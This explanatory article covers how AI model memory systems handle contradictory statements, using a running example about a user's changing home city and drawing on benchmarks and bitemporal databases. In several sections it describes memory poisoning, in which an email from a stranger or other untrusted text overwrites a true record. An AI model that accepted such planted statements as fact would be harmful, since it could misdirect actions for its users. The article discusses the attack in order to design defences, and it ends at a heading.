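# Telling real fact changes from hostile overwrites in AI assistant memory

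## Why is a contradiction in an assistant's memory hard to judge?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which on their own retain nothing from one conversation to the next. A model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. For long-term memory, software saves statements about the user outside the model and supplies the relevant ones in later sessions. If a user mentions being vegetarian in March, the assistant can then avoid suggesting a chicken recipe in June. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a redesign.

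An assistant's stored memories affect what it does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored preference can silently fill in the details of an action, and that a months-old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. People also move house, change jobs and stop liking certain foods, so an assistant with a memory will eventually receive a statement that contradicts a stored one. The new statement may be true, or someone may have planted it.

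### How a statement becomes a memory

A memory record is one statement, such as "Dana lives in Leeds", that the software extracts, stores between sessions, and later retrieves for the model. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design whose vocabulary later systems still use.

For extraction, their software takes the latest pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant, together with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair. A language model reads all this and lists the facts worth keeping. For storage, the software looks up the ten existing records closest in meaning to each new fact. It does so by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The model then receives the new fact alongside those ten records and picks one of four operations:

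- ADD creates a new record when no existing one has the same meaning.
- UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing record.
- DELETE removes a record that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", leaves the store as it is.

Later, when the user asks for something, a search retrieves the records that best match the request, and the application puts them into the model's prompt.

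The memory manager is the model or program that decides whether an input adds, changes or deletes records. The names of its four operations vary less between systems than their meanings do. Chhikara and colleagues use DELETE for a contradicted record. *MemGuard* (2026) uses UPDATE for adding detail, fixing an error and recording a changed value, but instructs the manager to prefer ADD when in doubt, to avoid overwriting valid history. *MemFactory* (2026) reserves its delete operation for facts that are obsolete or contradicted, which are two different conditions. In *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train their manager to respond to a change with both an ADD for the new value and an UPDATE that marks the old record as valid only until the date of the change. So when a user reports having moved, the manager may delete the old address, rewrite it or give it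 an end date, depending on the system. The operation's name describes only the edit, not the reason for it.

Mem0, which is also a commercial product, has since moved away from automatic overwriting. Mem0's *Add Memories* describes a current interface that makes a single model call and can only add memories. In its example, a user reports moving from Austin to Seattle, and the system can store the new fact without rewriting the old one. The application must explicitly request any update or deletion. This protects the old record, but the store now holds two home cities, and the choice between them is postponed until retrieval.

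One common way to choose between contradictory records is supersession, which means marking an old record as no longer current because a newer one replaces it. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes one such service, which returns the latest fact on a topic in search results and keeps the earlier version.

### Facts, files and graphs

The simplest kind of memory store is a list of facts, each a short sentence that the model has condensed from the conversation. In Mem0's documentation, the remark "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". By default, Mem0 keeps the condensed sentence and not the transcript.

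Other assistants keep notes in ordinary text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory, while the developer's application carries out each request. In the documentation's example, an edit replaces "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". The old value is then lost unless the application keeps earlier versions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a different file-based design, in which the manager archives each piece of raw conversation once before editing the notes, so the original wording survives even if the notes change.

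A graph stores facts as links between things, so an edge labeled "lives_in" might join the nodes Dana and Leeds. In Chhikara and colleagues' graph version of Mem0, a model checks each new link for conflicts with existing ones and marks outdated links as invalid instead of removing them, so the system can still answer questions about the past. Some graph stores also keep bitemporal records, which track when something was true separately from when the system recorded it (*Graph-based Agent Memory*, 2026).

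ChatGPT's newer memory fits none of these neatly. A background process reads across many conversations and rewrites a summary of the user. It can turn "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The record changes because time has passed, even though nobody has contradicted it.

### Dana's three cities

One small example will serve throughout.

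- On 5 January 2026 Dana tells her assistant that she lives in Leeds.
- On 10 March she tells it that she moved to Bristol on 1 March.
- On 20 March the assistant reads an email, not from Dana, which states that she moved to Hull on 15 March.

The email is an attack. Dana still lives in Bristol, and the sender wants the assistant to act as though she did not.

Suppose the manager follows last-writer-wins, the rule that the most recent statement replaces earlier ones. On 10 March, it correctly replaces Leeds with Bristol. On 20 March, it replaces Bristol with Hull, and if Dana then asks the assistant to send a parcel home, the parcel goes to Hull.

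If the manager instead refuses every change, the Hull email does no damage, but Dana's own message of 10 March has no effect either, and the store keeps supplying Leeds. Leeds is then a stale record, one that was once true and that the system still treats as current after the fact has changed. It had been stale since 1 March, nine days before the assistant could have known. Stale records do ordinary, irritating harm. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flew home, asked for take-out and got a list of places open in Singapore.

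As Zhao and colleagues describe the conflict, the manager must write the new input to follow a real change but must not write it if it is an attack, so no fixed write rule can handle both. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also rejects more real changes. The manager has to tell the two inputs apart, and the sentences alone give it very little evidence, since both name a city and a recent date and contradict the current record in the same way.

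Logicians who study belief change faced part of this problem long before language models existed. The classic rules for revising a set of beliefs, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, include a requirement called Success, which says that the revised set must always contain the new information. That is close to accepting every change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* also covers alternatives that give new information no priority for being new. In one of them, credibility-limited revision, the agent revises its beliefs to include a new statement if the statement belongs to a set C of credible statements; otherwise its beliefs stay the same. This approach would suit Dana's case, since Bristol should be in C and Hull should not. But the logic takes C as given, and for an assistant the whole difficulty is working out which statements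 belong in it.

### Four events that look alike

An assistant that believes a new statement must still decide what to do with the old one. Katsuno and Mendelzon made this point in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in Peter Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision*. They distinguished an update, which changes a knowledge base because the world has changed, from a revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same.

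The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. A report that there is a book on the table rules out the magazine. But if the report is that someone has just put a book there, the magazine may well be there too. Katsuno and Mendelzon's remedy was to attach a time to each statement. In Dana's case, the store begins with ⟨Leeds, January⟩. If she moves, the assistant adds ⟨Bristol, March⟩, and both pairs can be true. If she had lived in Bristol all along and the assistant had mistaken her office address for her home, it should add ⟨Bristol, January⟩ instead, which makes ⟨Leeds, January⟩ false because she has only one home.

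A move and a correction give the same answer to the question of where Dana lives today. The answers differ when she asks for help with a form that requires her address in February, which is Leeds if she has moved since then and Bristol if she was correcting a mistake.

Memory systems often don't distinguish between correcting a detail that was never true and updating one that used to be true. *MemOps* (2026), a test of memory operations in long conversations, defines an update as replacing an earlier value with "a corrected or superseding value". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* similarly invites users to say when a remembered detail is "incorrect or outdated".

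In the other two cases, the new value is false. One is an honest mistake by the memory manager. Dana mentions that her brother has moved to York, and the manager writes that Dana lives in York. Or she says she might try Cardiff next year, and a summary records the plan as settled. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that even an authorised summariser can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, describe how a system can store a preference correctly and then overwrite it with a wrong update, causing a failure that may appear only much later. The manager can also lose a new value and keep the old one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a failed replacement in which a traveller's old preference for economy flights stays active and the newer one for business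 class disappears.

The last case is a hostile overwrite, in which an attacker causes a write that replaces, retires or deletes a true record. The Hull email is an attempt at one. An attacker can do harm just by getting the true address marked as out of date, even if no false address is stored.

| What happened | Was the old record true? | What the store should hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the world: Dana moves from Leeds to Bristol | Yes, until 1 March | Leeds until 1 March, Bristol from then on |
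| Correction: Dana lived in Bristol all along | No | Bristol for the whole period |
| Honest mistake: the manager confuses Dana with her brother in York | Yes, and it still is | Bristol, unchanged |
| Hostile overwrite: a stranger's email places Dana in Hull | Yes, and it still is | Bristol, unchanged |

All four cases look the same, because in each one a new city replaces the old one. The mistake and the attack even require the same repair to this record, but they differ in what else needs checking. A confused manager may have mixed up other relatives too, while an attacker who got one email into memory may have sent several, so everything that came from that sender becomes suspect.

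Even a true statement may not justify changing the record. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of memory poisoning and repair, has a category for failures in which a less trustworthy source overrides a more trustworthy one, even if the content is accurate. If Dana really had moved to Hull, a memory manager that accepted a stranger's claim about it would have been right by luck, and would have accepted a false one the same way.

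### Who can supply the words

Most of the hostile cases are possible only because an assistant reads far more than Dana's messages. Lin and colleagues list four routes into memory: an explicit instruction from the user, an automatic summary of a conversation, something the agent observes while it works, and memory that another agent shares. The observed material includes web pages, emails, search results and the output of tools. When several people or agents use one store, any of them may be able to write a record that the others later retrieve. The attacker that Zhao and colleagues describe has no direct access to the memory and controls only text that the user did not write.

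Restricting memory to what the user types would keep out the Hull email, but it would also keep out legitimate updates. People connect their accounts so that the assistant will pick things up without being told, and ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. An email from Dana's removal firm might be the first sign of her next move, and a reliable one. The user's side of the conversation also isn't always in the user's own words. Zhao and colleagues count pasted text among the inputs an attacker can control, and Dana might paste in the Hull email herself to ask what it is about.

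A memory manager can also judge a record's source only if that source is still stored. Provenance is the stored account of where a record came from: the speaker, the channel, the date and the source text. Extraction can lose this information. If a model condenses an email into "Dana lives in Hull" and the store keeps nothing else, a manager that reads the record later cannot tell whether it came from an email or from something Dana said.

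## How does a system notice that a new statement replaces an old one?

The source of a new statement matters only after the memory manager notices that the statement and a stored record cannot both be current. This is harder than the Leeds and Bristol example suggests, because the manager has to do it across hundreds or thousands of records, and people rarely phrase an update the way they phrased the original.

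### Similar wording is a poor guide

Many memory systems begin by comparing embeddings, as Mem0's original design does. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. However, a very high score does not reliably indicate a repetition, nor does a slightly lower one reliably indicate a contradiction.

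In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured similarity in 98 labelled pairs of statements while developing MemStrata, a commercial memory system. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and duplicates averaged 0.800. Contradictions can score higher because they may change fewer words. "Dana lives in Bristol" differs from "Dana lives in Leeds" by one word, while "Leeds is where Dana has her home" repeats the fact but changes most of the sentence.

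Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, which is close to guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of the wanted kind scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He describes the figure as separating contradictions from duplicates in his abstract, but as separating duplicates from everything else in his results section. The best threshold he found, 0.98, picked out 15 pairs as duplicates, of which 10 were correct (a precision of 0.667), and missed 22 of the 32 duplicates.

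The test used a small sample and only one embedding model, and a larger sample might well reverse the order of the two averages. The main obstacle is that the two groups overlap, so there is no threshold a system could safely act on.

Similarity still works for making a shortlist. The 22 pairs in which the second statement was about something new had an average similarity of 0.477, and none scored above 0.62. Several designs therefore use similarity as a filter and leave the decision to a language model. *FadeMem* (2026) retrieves the stored memories above a similarity threshold and asks a model whether each is compatible with the new one, contradicts it, or contains it. *ROAM* (2026) uses five relations, which separate a conflict from a statement that only adds detail. For example, "The user lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts" adds detail to "The user lives in Massachusetts", and a memory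 manager that treated it as a move would record a change that never happened.

Such a design can only be as accurate as the model's judgement. Yadav built two versions using models small enough to run on a home computer, and they gave the outdated value for 25% to 60% of questions about changed facts.

### Matching what a statement is about

MemStrata's main method compares the structure of two statements and ignores their similarity. It has four steps.

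1. **Extract.** The software turns the sentence into a subject, a relation and an object. "Dana lives in Leeds" becomes (Dana, lives_in, Leeds).
2. **Normalise the key.** The subject and relation together form a key, here (Dana, lives_in). The software removes trivial differences in how keys are written. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), which describes a similar design, strips white space and converts everything to lower case.
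3. **Compare objects.** The software looks for a current record with the same key. If there is none, the fact is new. If the object is the same, the statement is a repetition. If the object differs, the new statement replaces the old one.
4. **Retire the old value.** MemStrata enters an end date on the old record, links it to its successor and leaves it out of later searches.

Once the triple exists, the comparison does not need a similarity threshold or a language model. Sentences that do not yield a clean triple go to a fallback that uses both.

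*Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves that a rule without keys must fail. Suppose a rule receives only each record's similarity score, age, category and status. It compares two preferences, one 30 days old with a similarity of 0.93 and the other one day old with a similarity of 0.95. In one history, both describe the user's taste in food, so the newer should replace the older. In another, the newer one describes the catering for an office party, so both should stay. The rule's inputs are identical in the two histories, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. To avoid this, something in the system has to supply what the records are about, whether that is a label in a database or a language model that reads both sentences.

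Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary retrieval, which stores every statement and fetches the ones closest to the question. The tests used four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts about software, such as renamed functions and new configuration values. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% correctly, and ordinary retrieval 20% to 47%. Much of that gap came from ordinary retrieval declining to answer. When Yadav forced it to answer, its accuracy rose to between 63% and 85%, and it gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. MemStrata gave the outdated value at most 3% of the time. Without its retirement step, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%.

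Retiring the old value before retrieval helps because models handle competing versions badly, even with instructions for choosing between them. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the four included the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B, and in every error the model gave the obsolete value. The obsolete values often matched real-world knowledge (the old statement gave Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, the new one Thomas Kyd), so the models' training may explain part of the drop. That explanation would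 not apply to a user's home address, which the models would not have learned in training.

MemStrata's results come from favourable test pairs, in which the old and new statements were identical except for one value. The software matched about 97% of these pairs. On a messier set of natural sentences, extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time. Yadav judged that set flawed and did not report it as a result, but names extraction as the limiting factor for ordinary language.

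Key matching is also indifferent to truth: the Hull email shares a key with the Bristol record and would replace it.

### Where keys go wrong

Comparing objects makes sense only if the relation takes one value at a time. A person has one date of birth but may speak several languages. If Dana's record is (Dana, speaks, English) and she mentions that she also speaks Spanish, the four steps above would retire the English record. A system needs to distinguish single-valued relations from those that can hold several values. For the latter, it should add the new value and keep the old one until something indicates that the old one no longer holds.

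Drawing up that list is hard. *Ontology-Driven Structural Regularization for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) took 11 relations that ought to have exactly one value and checked them against ReDocRED, a standard collection of documents with labelled facts. In 7% of cases there were two values, and for date of death the figure was 15%. The paper then allowed two values for those relations. That suits a project extracting facts from documents, but a memory manager that did the same would keep both Leeds and Bristol as current homes. Most people have one home, but some have two, so "I've got a place in Whitby now" could mean a move or a second home.

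Keys can also be too narrow. The system may extract the relation "lives_in" from one sentence and "home_city" or "relocated_to" from another. Lower-casing doesn't make these keys match, so the system stores Leeds and Bristol under separate keys and never compares them. This leaves a stale record in memory, which the method was supposed to prevent.

If the designer makes the keys broader to avoid this, unrelated facts start to collide. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a system that filed a user's permanent allergy under "health_state". When the user later caught a cold, the system stored it under the same key, replacing the allergy. The replacement rule worked as designed, but the assistant lost a fact that could be very important when it next suggested a recipe. In Spencer's tests, 120 of 161 facts were assigned to the right class for how long they were likely to last, so about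 a quarter were exposed to this sort of error or its opposite.

Some statements conflict only when the system drops their context. Dana may want an aisle seat on long flights and a window seat on short ones. If the system stores only (Dana, prefers_seat, aisle) and (Dana, prefers_seat, window), she seems to have changed her mind. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates such conflicts from real changes and user corrections, and warns against applying one newest-wins rule to all of them. *MemConflict* (2026) includes them in its test as "conditional" conflicts, in which the right answer gives both the value and the condition under which it holds. The natural fix is to make the condition part of the key. This works only if the user states the condition, and someone booking a flight to Edinburgh may ask for a window seat without mentioning that the choice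 depends on the flight's length.

### Changes that nobody states

All of this assumes that the new statement mentions the fact it replaces, but often it doesn't. Dana might never tell her assistant that she has moved, and instead ask which day the bins go out in Bristol.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) introduces a test of such implicit conflicts and divides them into two types. In the first, the user implies a new value for an attribute without stating that it has changed. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the second, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later says that they broke a leg playing basketball. The later statement doesn't mention commuting, and no key connects it to the earlier one, but a plan for next week's commute should not involve a bicycle.

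The second type also shows that it can be hard to tell what has been replaced. The leg will heal, so the cycling record is only temporarily unusable. Another example requires a bolder inference. A user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The system is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user could plausibly be on holiday.

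STALE contains 400 scenarios, which a language model generated and human experts reviewed and edited. Each pair of statements is placed among unrelated conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each history is followed by three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, that mentions neither statement but depends on the change.

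The paper dates from May 2026, and the strongest models it tested date from February and March of that year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 55.2%. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so their scores reflect a weak model as well as their own designs. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same attribute, and the second is for changes that spread to another attribute.

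| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the outdated premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 (with GPT-4o-mini) | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep (with GPT-4o-mini) | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
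| CUPMem (with GPT-4o-mini) | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Neither Mem0 nor Zep, a commercial system that stores facts as a dated graph, improved on the bare model. The full history did not fit in the bare model's context window, so the researchers removed some of the irrelevant conversations, which slightly favours the bare model in the comparison.

LightMem scored 17.8%, the highest of the existing memory systems. When a new statement arrived, LightMem's search found the old record it affected in 60.5% of cases, but the model judged that the record needed updating in only 3.3% of those cases. Without an update, both versions stayed in the store, and a later question about the old fact usually brought up the old record first.

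CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision when the new statement arrives. It sorts memories into fixed areas of life, such as health and routine, and a model must mark each affected record as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. It also searches other areas the change is likely to affect, so if a user says they have moved, it checks the records about their commute. When answering a question, CUPMem relies only on records that passed the check, and it rejects the question's premise if the record behind it did not pass.

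With the same GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain was in recognising changes and rejecting outdated premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The assistant could report that the user no longer cycled and still include cycling in the plan.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) addresses that last failure. Its method, StateAuditor, lets the assistant draft a reply and then compares the draft with every attribute that has changed, including those missing from the draft. A model proposes the changes, and ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence exists and that the new statement is later than the old. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the replies and GPT-5.5 proposing changes and revising drafts, StateAuditor scored 73.6% on the full test, against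 68.6% for Sun and He's previous version. A variant reached 87.9%, but Sun and He present it only as an upper bound because it processed all three questions about a scenario together, which no real assistant could do. The method brought no gain on a harder set of scenarios that they wrote themselves.

*TRACE* (September 2026) reports about 90% with a Gemini model on two portions of STALE's harder type, changes that spread. Its simple baseline scored 78% and 70% on those portions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on that type in the original study. A large part of the improvement must therefore come from the model or the set-up rather than TRACE's method. Still, the 55.2% reported in May 2026 is clearly out of date as a measure of what is possible.

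### Tests with stated updates

FactConsolidation is the best-known test of explicitly stated updates. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built it from pairs of encyclopaedic facts, one true and one rewritten to contradict it. The facts form a numbered list in which the rewritten version always comes later, and the instructions specify that newer facts have larger numbers. Some questions need a single fact, while others, such as where a certain person's spouse died, need several facts linked together. The later statement is always the right answer, so the test does not penalise a system that accepts every new statement.

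Two groups have since measured how well a simple rule does on this test. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), a model lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, and ordinary code then picks the one with the highest number. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses no language model. It extracts subjects and relations with 35 handwritten sentence patterns and keeps the latest value for each key. The figures below are for the longest list, which has about 262,000 tokens.

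| System | Single fact | Chain of facts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 7% | 3% | Hu and colleagues |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% | Hu and colleagues |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48% | 3% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini with the whole list | 78% | 28% | Hu and colleagues |
| List matches, pick newest (GPT-4o-mini) | 82% | 27% | Reddy and Challaram |
| List matches, pick newest (GPT-4o) | 93% | 41% | Reddy and Challaram |
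| Sentence patterns, keep latest value | 88% | 36% | Pakhomov and Nijkamp |

Mem0 and Zep ran on GPT-4o-mini, the same model Reddy and Challaram used to reach 82%, so the model doesn't explain why Mem0 and Zep scored lower. But both products are designed to remember conversations, and a list of invented encyclopaedia entries is an unusual input for them.

The low scores on chains also partly reflect flaws in the answer key. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's rule correctly answered 80.25% of the 800 questions across all list lengths. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one had overwritten, so a system that follows the test's instructions perfectly will be marked wrong. For example, one list states that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, but the official answer to a question that depends on the capital is still based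 on New Delhi.

Replaced facts are harder to detect in conversation than in a numbered list. LongMemEval, a test built from long chat histories, includes questions about details that the user later changed. Reddy and Challaram tried their method on 45 of these questions, and it got 26 right, against 29 for a model that just read the retrieved text and answered. Picking the newest candidate is easy, but the method loses its advantage when it has to recognise the candidates in ordinary talk.

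In *Supersede*, Patel (2026), who works for a company that sells memory software, first tested leading models on artificial histories with plainly worded updates, and they scored 100% with the text in view. Patel then used 78 LongMemEval questions to separate reading from remembering. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when given the relevant conversations, but 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters and rewritten after each session. Because that limit is very small, Patel also tried longer notes and histories of different lengths, using the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 25 questions. Accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the history grew from about two sessions to about 48, and notes 24 times as long brought no improvement. The typical error was that the notes no longer contained the changed fact. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that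 it had no information about Rachel.

### Why one system gets such different scores

A-MEM, a research memory system, scored 5.1% on STALE but 88.4% in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), the best of the memory systems tested there. The scores can both be right because the tests differed. STALE's questions cover changes that nobody stated, and GPT-4o-mini answered them. The other study used its own questions and a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash.

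Researchers disagree about how much the answering model matters. Long and colleagues (2026) warn in *MemTrace: Probing What Final Accuracy Misses in Long-Term Memory* (not the *MemTrace* of Deng and colleagues) that changing the model can move a system across much of a ranking. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven systems and found that their order hardly changed with the model but did change with the test. These findings are compatible, since a better model can raise every system's score without changing their order. However, a score obtained with GPT-4o-mini in one paper is not comparable with one obtained with a 2026 model in another.

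The length of the history can also change which method does better. Spencer compared a short summary that the system keeps rewriting with a graph that keeps everything. After three weeks of simulated messages, the summary led 81% to 76%. After nine weeks, the graph led 90% to 78%, because the system had dropped older facts to keep the summary within its size limit.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. FactConsolidation counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected words. Poikarayil and colleagues found that this rule rejected "goalie" where the key had "goaltender", and accepted the obsolete "rugby union" because it contains the new answer, "rugby". Other tests use a language model as the judge, and *Uni-Mem* (2026) found that a different judging prompt lowered one system's score by 9.7 percentage points. Repeating the judgement matters far less. When *Auditing Long-Term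 Memory Evaluation* (2026) had a judge mark the same LongMemEval answers again, only three verdicts changed.

LongMemEval's instructions to the judge, which *HEAMS* (2026) reproduces, are lenient about updates. A reply that gives both the old value and the new one counts as correct, as long as the updated answer is the required one. A system that never marked Leeds as outdated could therefore pass by answering that Dana has lived in Leeds and now lives in Bristol. That reply is fine in conversation, but an assistant addressing a parcel has to choose one city.

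## How do validity intervals and two clocks record a change?

Dana's assistant needs her current city to address a parcel and an earlier one to help with a form about February. A memory store needs more than one date on each record to supply both.

### Valid time and system time

Valid time is the period when a fact is true in the world, and system time is the period when the store holds a given version of the record. Dana moved to Bristol on 1 March and told her assistant on 10 March, so the Bristol record's valid time begins on 1 March and its system time begins on 10 March.

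Database researchers drew this distinction decades before AI assistants had memories. By the mid-1980s, they had proposed many schemes for dating records, with confusingly varied names. In *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) defined valid time and transaction time (another name for system time) and classified databases by which of the two they record.

A database that keeps neither valid time nor system time holds only current values, and each update destroys the old one. A database that keeps only system time can recover any earlier state of its contents, but it would date Dana's move to 10 March, when the news arrived, and could not correct its record of the first nine days of the month. A database that keeps only valid time can date the move correctly, but it discards its earlier contents. If the assistant had sent a parcel to Leeds on 5 March, the database could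 not show why.

Snodgrass and Ahn argued that future databases should support both clocks, along with a third kind of date that the database stores without interpreting, such as the one printed on a promotion letter. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a paper on a graph-based retrieval system, gives the practical reason for the second clock. A company that has to explain a past decision needs to know what its system would have answered at the time, which may differ from what was true then.

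The SQL standard added both clocks in SQL:2011, published in December 2011. According to a University of Arizona page, the standard's "application-time period tables" are essentially valid-time tables, and its "system-versioned tables" are essentially transaction-time tables. Memory systems often implement both clocks themselves. Niksarli and Baheti (2026) remark in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* that most applications make little use of the standard's features, and the database behind *TOKI* (2026) doesn't offer them.

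### Half-open intervals and the test for a contradiction

These designs write each period as a half-open interval, [start, end), which includes the start and excludes the end. If Dana's time in Leeds is [5 January, 1 March) and her time in Bristol starts on 1 March, then 1 March belongs only to Bristol. If the intervals included both ends, 1 March would belong to both cities, and the store would detect a contradiction every time somebody moved. Ending the Leeds record on 28 February would avoid this but leave a gap once the store recorded hours as well as days.

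Two half-open intervals [s₁, e₁) and [s₂, e₂) overlap exactly when s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Time and Space* to define a conflict. Two facts conflict if their valid times overlap and their values exclude each other, as two employers do for someone who can have only one. Records that consist of a subject, a relation and an object therefore conflict only if they have the same subject, the same single-valued relation, different objects and overlapping valid times.

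Before 10 March, the Leeds record has no end date, so its valid time is [5 January, ∞). Dana's message adds a Bristol record with valid time [1 March, ∞). Both inequalities hold because 5 January and 1 March each come before infinity, so the two records contradict each other. Once the store sets the Leeds record's end date to 1 March, the second inequality becomes "1 March is earlier than 1 March", which is false, so the records no longer contradict each other and the store can keep both.

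The dates in the sources limit how precise this test can be. Cheng and colleagues have specified their conflict detector but not yet built it. It would report only a potential conflict if two records place a person in different cities on the same day, because people travel. They define an open end as "still true as far as the system knows". The Bristol record looks the same whether Dana still lives there or has left without mentioning it, so a record with an open end may be out of date.

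### Dana's records after each message

Dana didn't say on 5 January how long she had lived in Leeds, so this example assumes that the store uses the date of her message as the start. It also assumes that the memory manager accepts the Hull email on 20 March. The store never edits the city or the valid time in an existing row. When its record of Dana changes, it sets an end to the affected row's system time and writes new rows.

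| Row | City | Valid time | System time, seen after 5 January | Seen after 10 March | Seen after 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 5 January to open | 5 January to open | 5 January to 10 March | 5 January to 10 March |
| 2 | Leeds | 5 January to 1 March | – | 10 March to open | 10 March to open |
| 3 | Bristol | 1 March to open | – | 10 March to open | 10 March to 20 March |
| 4 | Bristol | 1 March to 15 March | – | – | 20 March to open |
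| 5 | Hull | 15 March to open | – | – | 20 March to open |

After Dana's message of 10 March, the store closes row 1, which recorded her as living in Leeds with no end date. It adds row 2 to keep the part of row 1 that is still true, and row 3 to record Bristol as her home. The Hull email then changes row 3 in the same way.

An as-of query asks what the store held on one date about another date. If v is the date in the world and s is the date of the store's knowledge, the query returns the rows for which

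valid start ≤ v < valid end, and system start ≤ s < system end.

The answer to where Dana lived on 5 March depends on the system date used in the query. On 8 March the store held only row 1, whose valid time includes 5 March, so a query as of that date returns Leeds. A query as of 12 March excludes row 1, because its system time ended on 10 March. Rows 2 and 3 qualify by system time, but row 2's valid time stops at 1 March, so the query uses row 3 and returns Bristol.

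The first answer is wrong about Dana, but it correctly reports what the store recorded, which explains why a parcel went to Leeds. *TGMS* (2026), which describes a graph database with both clocks, adds a precaution. A query about 8 March must also hide row 1's closing date, because row 1 was still open on 8 March.

### A move and a correction leave different rows

If Dana's message of 10 March had instead been a correction, and Leeds had been only her office address, the store would hold two rows.

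| Row | City | Valid time | System time, seen after 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 5 January to open | 5 January to 10 March |
| 2 | Bristol | 5 January to open | 10 March to open |

No current row lists Leeds for January and February, so the store returns Bristol for the February form. A query for the answer as known on 8 March still returns Leeds, as it does after a move, because the store held the mistaken record then and has kept it.

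Snodgrass and Ahn's original example, a table of university staff, contains one real change and one correction. Merrie was promoted from associate to full professor on 1 December 1982, but the promotion wasn't recorded until 15 December. The database then ended her old rank on 1 December and added the new one. Tom was entered as a full professor from 5 December, and on 7 December someone noticed that he was an associate professor. The corrected row has the same valid start date as the wrong one, so Tom's current history no longer shows him as a full professor. A query for Merrie's rank on 5 December, the day Tom arrived, returns "associate" as of 10 December and "full" as of 20 December.

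*TGMS* separates the two edits into a "retract" operation, which ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, and a "correct" operation, which ends the system time of a wrong version and records a replacement. This lets the store represent Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction between an update and a revision. The memory manager still has to work out from Dana's words which one she means, and "It's Bristol now" is much clearer than "It's Bristol".

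### How Graphiti ends a fact

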